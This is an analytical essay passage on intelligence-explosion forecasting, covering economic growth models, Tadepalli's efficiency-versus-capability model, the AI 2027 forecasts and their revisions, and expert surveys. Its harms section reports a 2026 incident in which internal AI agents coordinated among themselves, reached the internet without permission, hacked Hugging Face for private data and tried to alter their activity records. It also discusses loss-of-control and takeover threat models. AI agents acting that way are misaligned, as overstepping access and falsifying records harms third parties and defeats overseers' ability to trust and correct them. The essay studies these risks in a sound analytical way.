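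Two feedback loops that would each die out alone can keep each other going. In a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose each unit of progress in software leads to 0.7 units of further software progress in the next round, and hardware works the same way. If both start with 1 unit, progress in each falls to 0.7, then 0.49, and so on towards zero. Now suppose each unit in either field also leads to 0.4 units in the other. Progress in each then rises from 1 to 1.1, then 1.21, and so on. An estimate of r for software alone could therefore be below 1 even though the whole system is explosive.

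The two models disagree less than their dates suggest. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, and Jones and Tonetti find that growth can explode once machines have taken over the weak links. Their dates, six years and more than thirty, differ mainly because of how quickly automation advances in each model. If Reed is right that AI needs years of practice in each occupation, the slower automation rates are closer to the truth. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues), the benefits to the wider economy likewise depend on whether companies deploy AI throughout it.

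A six-year singularity also requires people to build factories, power supplies and machines faster than any economy has. The simulation is good evidence that the loops could reinforce each other, but weaker evidence about when that would happen.

### Which harms need a changed economy

Extreme effects could occur before any of this happens. Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but "may actually speed up the risks". Production fails if any link fails, so an attacker only has to break one.

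In the model behind the first table, with σ = 0.3, infinitely good software adds less than 1% to output. If an attack instead cut software's contribution by 90%, and nothing could replace it, output would fall by about half. Businesses would find ways to limit the damage, so the real loss should be smaller, but it could still be far larger than the gain.

Chan and colleagues name three kinds of harm that an intelligence explosion could make worse: dangers may arrive faster than society can respond, people may lose control of AI systems, and the checks that stop anyone from gaining too much power may weaken. They don't sort these harms by how much economic change each requires, but the mechanisms they describe give some indication.

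| Harm | What has to happen outside AI companies | Does it need broad economic change? |
|---|---|---|
| Mass unemployment | Employers in many industries adopt AI | Yes |
| Large cyberattacks | Someone turns a capable system on existing networks | No |
| An engineered pandemic | Someone makes and releases a virus that AI helped to design | No |
| Loss of control | Very little at first, since it can begin inside one company | No |
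| A decisive military lead | Little in cyberspace, but new equipment and factories for most other weapons | Partly |
| Rule without people's cooperation | A government automates its key functions | Mostly within the state |

Slow adoption protects most against mass unemployment, because adoption itself causes the harm. It protects much less against cyberattacks. AI could practise hacking inside a data centre, because it is easy to check whether an attack has got into a network. Reed's argument is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt that AI will soon manage large companies than to doubt that it will soon be able to break into their networks.

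In cybersecurity, defenders can use AI too, and Chan and colleagues think that attack and defence might keep pace. Biology is less balanced. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. The slow feedback that holds back drug discovery should also hold back virus design, but an attacker doesn't have to spend years proving that a product is safe.

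Among the extreme effects, loss of control depends least on the outside world. As AI takes over AI research, people could lose the opportunity and the expertise to notice when something is wrong, and a system with harmful goals might pass them on to the successors it helps to train. A mild version of this danger occurred in 2026, without any customer having to adopt the agents involved. OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents instead coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to alter the records of what they had done.

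Such systems also don't have to be better than people at everything. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that more limited systems can be hard to control if their owners run them in large numbers or connect them to important decisions. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, makes a much stronger claim in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He argues that people might have very little chance of controlling a system even if all its training took place inside a data centre. He thinks there is a 1 in 3 chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nothing slows progress down. This estimate is one expert's judgement, and it would be too high if Reed is right about how much such a system would have to learn outside the data centre.

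Checks on power could erode at different speeds. A state with a modest lead in AI might quickly turn it into a decisive advantage in cyberspace, and a rival that feared this might strike first. A few people with secret access to the best systems might use them to persuade key decision-makers. Replacing soldiers and officials with AI would take longer, but it could remove an old protection, the need for many people to cooperate in any seizure of power.

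Chan and colleagues acknowledge several reasons why these harms might not follow. AI may become superhuman in cybersecurity and mathematics well before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society some warning. AI could also speed up safety research. If other companies and countries soon obtain similar systems, perhaps no one will keep a large lead, although more people could then misuse the systems.

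Some extreme effects are therefore compatible with ordinary economic growth. Even in Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, in which income is only 13% above its old trend in 2060, AI systems could be able to disable a power grid or escape their developer's control. An economist who finds good reasons to doubt 30% annual growth has shown that one extreme effect is unlikely, but has given little reason to doubt these others.

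Claims about the most extreme outcomes still need their own arguments. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a financial collapse, a regional war or even an unprecedented global disaster would not by itself cause human extinction, because people live in many different places and some could adapt. An argument that humans would go extinct has to explain why every attempt to intervene, survive and recover would fail.

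## What the steps imply when they are combined

The steps towards an intelligence explosion depend on each other. AI that can do every research task adds little if a company can only afford to run a few copies. Even a million copies would not help much if they all had to wait for a person to choose the next experiment. A quantitative model that combines several steps can show how much each one matters given the others, although uncertainty in any of its inputs makes its results uncertain too.

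### Capability and efficiency

Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published such a model in October 2026 in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, its research output per unit of compute on those tasks. He holds fixed the number of human researchers and the compute that runs AI researchers.

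In the model, tasks can only partly replace each other, so the ones AI can't do limit how much the others can add to output. The table uses Tadepalli's formula with his central value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks. It shows a company's research output as a multiple of what its human staff would produce without AI.

| AI labour relative to human labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
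|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 207 | 959 |

Output becomes very large only when AI labour grows and AI can also do more of the tasks. If AI can do only half of the tasks, multiplying AI labour by 100 raises output only from 4.3 to 5.8. If AI labour stays at ten times human labour, output can't exceed 11 however many tasks AI learns, because the company has to spread the same labour over more of them.

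For acceleration to sustain itself, both of these returns must exceed 1:

efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research labour

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share of research shrinks / [(1 − σ) × growth rate of research labour]

The efficiency condition is the earlier threshold for r, applied to the cost of running AI. The capability condition concerns how quickly the tasks that only people can do stop being a bottleneck. It is easier to meet when σ is high, because other tasks can then substitute for more of the ones that only people can do.

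Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold per year and research staff about 2.4-fold. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86. Their ratio gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to estimate because nobody has published a full list of research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead. He assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length but no longer ones, and calculates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human-only work. He attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to growth in training compute, which an explosion on fixed chips couldn't rely on. On these figures, better software shrinks the human-only share by about 69% per year, and about 28% would be enough. His estimate of capability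 returns is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

The 60% figure comes from only 15 METR tasks longer than four hours, and including tasks down to one hour halves it to about 30%. A more basic problem is that length may not be what stops AI from doing a task. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could run hundreds of experiments but chose badly between ideas, a choice that might take a good researcher an afternoon. If there are a few essential tasks that only people can do, whatever their length, the human-only share eventually stops shrinking and capability returns fall to zero.

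To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Only efficiency was too slow in 37%, only capability in 7%, and both in 7%. He stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence and the data are too noisy for a precise figure.

The 49% also includes accelerations too slow to fit years of progress into months. In the long run of Tadepalli's model, each 1% increase in cumulative research raises the growth rate by (r − 1)%, where r is the lower of the two returns. At his central estimate of 1.07, the increase is 0.07%, so cumulative research would have to grow by a factor of about 10^14 to make progress ten times as fast. If r were 2, it would have to grow only tenfold.

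### The number that matters most

Efficiency is the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations. Knowing its growth rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the slowest fifth.

Tadepalli combines four estimates of this rate, giving half the weight to the first in the table and a sixth to each of the others. The last column shows the efficiency returns that each estimate would imply on its own.

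| What the estimate measures | Gain per year | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| Compute to train language models to a fixed performance | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Compute to train image-recognition models to a fixed performance | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Gains from better algorithms that don't depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 0.1 |

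The last estimate leaves out methods whose gains grow with model size, and those methods account for most past progress. It is a useful warning about a world with a fixed stock of chips, where models can't keep getting bigger. But it is probably too pessimistic, because a new method could still bring a large gain at the scale companies have already reached.

The model's most serious omission is compute for experiments and training. Tadepalli acknowledges that experiments may be one of the biggest bottlenecks, but his equations don't include them. Ho and Whitfill correct for a fixed stock of chips by dividing returns by three. Applying that correction here would lower efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 0.36, and even the top of the interval would fall to 0.84. The correction may be too harsh, but the 49% result is best read as assuming that step 4 is not an obstacle.

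Other omissions make an explosion look less likely than it might be. In the model, AI never automates all of research, and an AI system that chose research directions better than the best human would count only as more efficient at that task. Some forecasters expect this kind of superhuman judgement to drive an explosion.

### The *AI 2027* forecast and its revisions

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which accompanies the scenario *AI 2027*, estimates how fast AI would improve once it could do all the coding at an AI company. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that AI reaches this point in March 2027 and that training compute stops growing. For each later milestone, they estimate how long people alone would need to reach it, then how much AI would speed up the work.

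| Milestone | Speed-up of AI software research | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 15% chance of no time, otherwise about 4 years | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence in every cognitive task | 2,000 times | – | April 2028 |

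This forecast includes the bottleneck from step 2. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that superhuman coders would make coding about 100 times as fast but research only five times as fast, because people would still choose and interpret the experiments.

The numbers further down the table are much less certain. The 80% interval for the 19-year estimate runs from 2.3 to 380 years. At a constant 25 times the human pace, 2.3 years of human work would take about five weeks, and 380 years would take 15 years. The interval for the final date runs from June 2027 to after 2100. In a disclaimer added in December 2025, the forecasters acknowledge that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

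The AI 2027 team has revised its work several times. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) records that Lifland lengthened his estimates in May 2025, a month after publication, in response to feedback. At the end of the year, the team published a new model in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). With median settings, it predicts the superhuman coder in December 2031 instead of January 2027. The team breaks the delay down roughly as follows.

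| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it automates coding | 2 years |
| Compute and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Research needs compute for experiments as well as labour | 1 year |
| New estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow | 1 year |

Part of the two-year delay came from a bug, and part came from the old model not properly allowing for software improvements getting harder to find. Correcting how the model handled steps 2, 3 and 4 therefore moved the date much more than new evidence did.

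The revised model also makes an explosion after full automation less likely. It focuses on research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Suppose research taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find. Better taste can then keep research accelerating by itself if

m > β

In the old model, each doubling of how much AI speeds up research took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before if only taste improves. Successive doublings still get faster in 38% of simulations.

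Lifland's model gives a 43% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within three years. He puts the chance at 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy. He told the podcast AXRP, in *50* (2026), that his median estimate for this transition was two years, with about a one in five chance that it takes more than ten.

The forecast dates have since moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the forecasts slightly further.

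### Forecasts built on guesses

The standard objection to such models is that nobody has measured their most important numbers. In an exchange below his Interconnects essay, Nathan Lambert objected to the estimate that people would need about five years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher, calling it "not well grounded". A reader defending *AI 2027* agreed, but replied that anyone who wants to know how the future will go has to guess at such questions.

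The AI Futures Project expands on this reply. Its forecasters say that only some of their model's parameters rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. They add that someone who forecasts without a model makes the same guesses in their head, where no one can inspect them. Anyone who disagrees with a parameter can change it on the project's website and see the resulting forecast.

Outsiders could find mistakes in the forecast, which supports this defence. Lifland told AXRP that he adjusted the timelines model after criticism from Peter Johnson and from titotal, a pseudonymous writer, though he thought titotal too dismissive of this kind of work. Corrections can move the model's answer by five years, which is a good reason not to rely on any particular date from it. The model is more useful for finding out which assumptions matter.

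Kokotajlo himself trusts the model's estimate of when AI will automate coding more than its estimate of how fast an explosion would be. At the end of 2025 he thought disputes about how to model an explosion mattered more than evidence about any single parameter. Tadepalli's finding that the growth rate of efficiency is the largest uncertainty is compatible with this, because it applies only within Tadepalli's model.

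### What forecasters and researchers expect

Surveys can show whether other informed people share these expectations. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports a pilot study run with the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in general forecasting competitions.

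For the main question, participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Progress would then be at least three times as fast as in those six years.

| Median forecast | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
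| The same, if AI does better than people on open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | Above 18% | Below 0.5% |

The second row suggests that the two groups disagreed mostly about step 1. When the superforecasters assumed that AI could do month-long research projects, their forecast more than doubled and nearly matched the experts'. The experts' median barely moved, perhaps because they already expected such systems.

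The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, and they still disagreed when they assumed a tenfold acceleration. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AI that can do nearly everything, and expected huge changes to follow. The superforecasters were split on what it implied, and expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects.

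With 18 participants, one unusual forecaster can shift a median noticeably, and METR says the experts don't represent the field. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled doesn't settle the main question either, because it covers one company and uses a more recent baseline.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But 16 interviews also included technical doubts about explosive growth.

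The definition that interviewees heard may have made it easier to agree. It described each generation of AI as building the next "faster and better than the last time", but then called the result "exponential growth", which could also describe a steady pace. The interviews are a good source of reasons for each view, but they don't reliably show how common each view is, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part and ten of them came through personal contacts or referrals.

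Many interviewees had said what would change their minds. Several named longer time horizons, and one wondered when AI would reach a 40-hour horizon, perhaps after five more doublings. METR's estimates reached about that level in November 2026. That should sway anyone who doubted that AI could keep working for so long, but it is less relevant to the more common doubt about whether AI can generate and judge ideas. Fifteen interviewees distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate.

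### Why informed people still differ

In the exchange between Lambert and the reader, a disagreement about early steps grows. The reader expected superhuman coders to make AI research about three times as fast, less than the fivefold speed-up in *AI 2027*. Lambert doubted the fivefold figure and thought research speed depended more on compute than on ability. The reader expected people alone to need 3 to 10 years to go from superhuman coders to superhuman researchers. Lambert expected that gap to be much harder to close, because he thought AI's gains in coding didn't necessarily carry over to scientific reasoning and intuition.

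Two forecasters could agree that AI will soon write all the code and still expect very different timelines, because they disagree about how long the work would take people and how much AI speeds it up. If the work would take people four years and AI makes it five times faster, it takes less than ten months. If it would take people fifteen years and AI only doubles their pace, it takes seven and a half years.

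People who accept full automation can still disagree about what drives step 3. Slow growth in efficiency is strong evidence against an explosion if step 3 depends mainly on cheaper AI researchers, but weaker evidence if it depends mainly on superhuman research taste, as the AI Futures Project believes. On step 4, Tadepalli leaves out experiments, the AI Futures Project's model includes them, and Ho and Whitfill's correction makes them decisive. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 of the 25 interviews, but some of those researchers considered it an engineering problem and others a physical barrier to explosive growth.

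Field and colleagues found that researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company staff had watched earlier objections turn out to be wrong, and they may know about systems outsiders have not seen. But people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join such companies, which have to impress investors. One academic said colleagues might call someone who raised the subject "a bit of a crackpot". Neither group's confidence is therefore a good substitute for data that both can examine.

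### Measurements that would narrow the gap

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics, several of which match the uncertain steps.

| Metric | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| AI performance on choosing research ideas as well as coding | Step 1, whether AI can supply judgement |
| How researchers divide their time, including time spent checking AI's work | Step 2, how much faster tasks speed up research |
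| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance | Step 3, the growth rate of efficiency |
| Division of compute between training, experiments and running AI researchers | Step 4, whether AI labour can make up for a shortage of experiments |

The third metric corresponds to Tadepalli's largest uncertainty. Ideally, companies would report the fall in compute separately for training and running models, and would distinguish the effects of better methods from those of scale. For example, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older network design in training runs of 10^15 operations, but 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times that size.

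Research taste has no established measure. Lifland told AXRP that how fast it improves is the most important parameter for a fast explosion, and that essentially nobody had studied this publicly. He suggests testing how well AI systems predict the results of experiments. A company could do this cheaply with its own records, by showing a model the plans for a thousand past experiments and comparing its predictions with the staff's, provided the model hadn't learned the results in training.

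Chan and colleagues also propose reporting compute as a share of all research spending. A rising share could mean that AI is replacing people, but it could also have other causes. Suppose the share rises from 70% to 80% at two companies, but one uses the additional chips to run AI researchers and the other uses them for a larger training run. Only a breakdown of compute by use would show the difference.

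Companies regard such figures as commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect them confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry totals. Someone independent would also need to check them, because a company that feared government intervention could understate how much it had automated. Even accurate figures might not show that an explosion was approaching. If a single human task still held back all the rest, automating it would barely change the metrics but could greatly speed up progress.

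Some of the data already exist. Anthropic has sorted its research into 378 task categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each, but it has published only totals. The individual ratings would let Tadepalli check whether AI takes over short tasks before long ones. OpenAI has published the growth in the share of research compute that runs its AI coding systems, but not the share itself.

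A quarterly breakdown of spending on staff, experiments and AI labour would fill some of these gaps. Suppose a company doubled its total research labour by running more AI, while its compute for experiments stayed the same. If efficiency then improved about 26% faster, that would match Ho and Whitfill's correction. A much larger speed-up would suggest that AI labour can replace many of the experiments, and almost no speed-up would suggest that progress was limited by the compute available for experiments.
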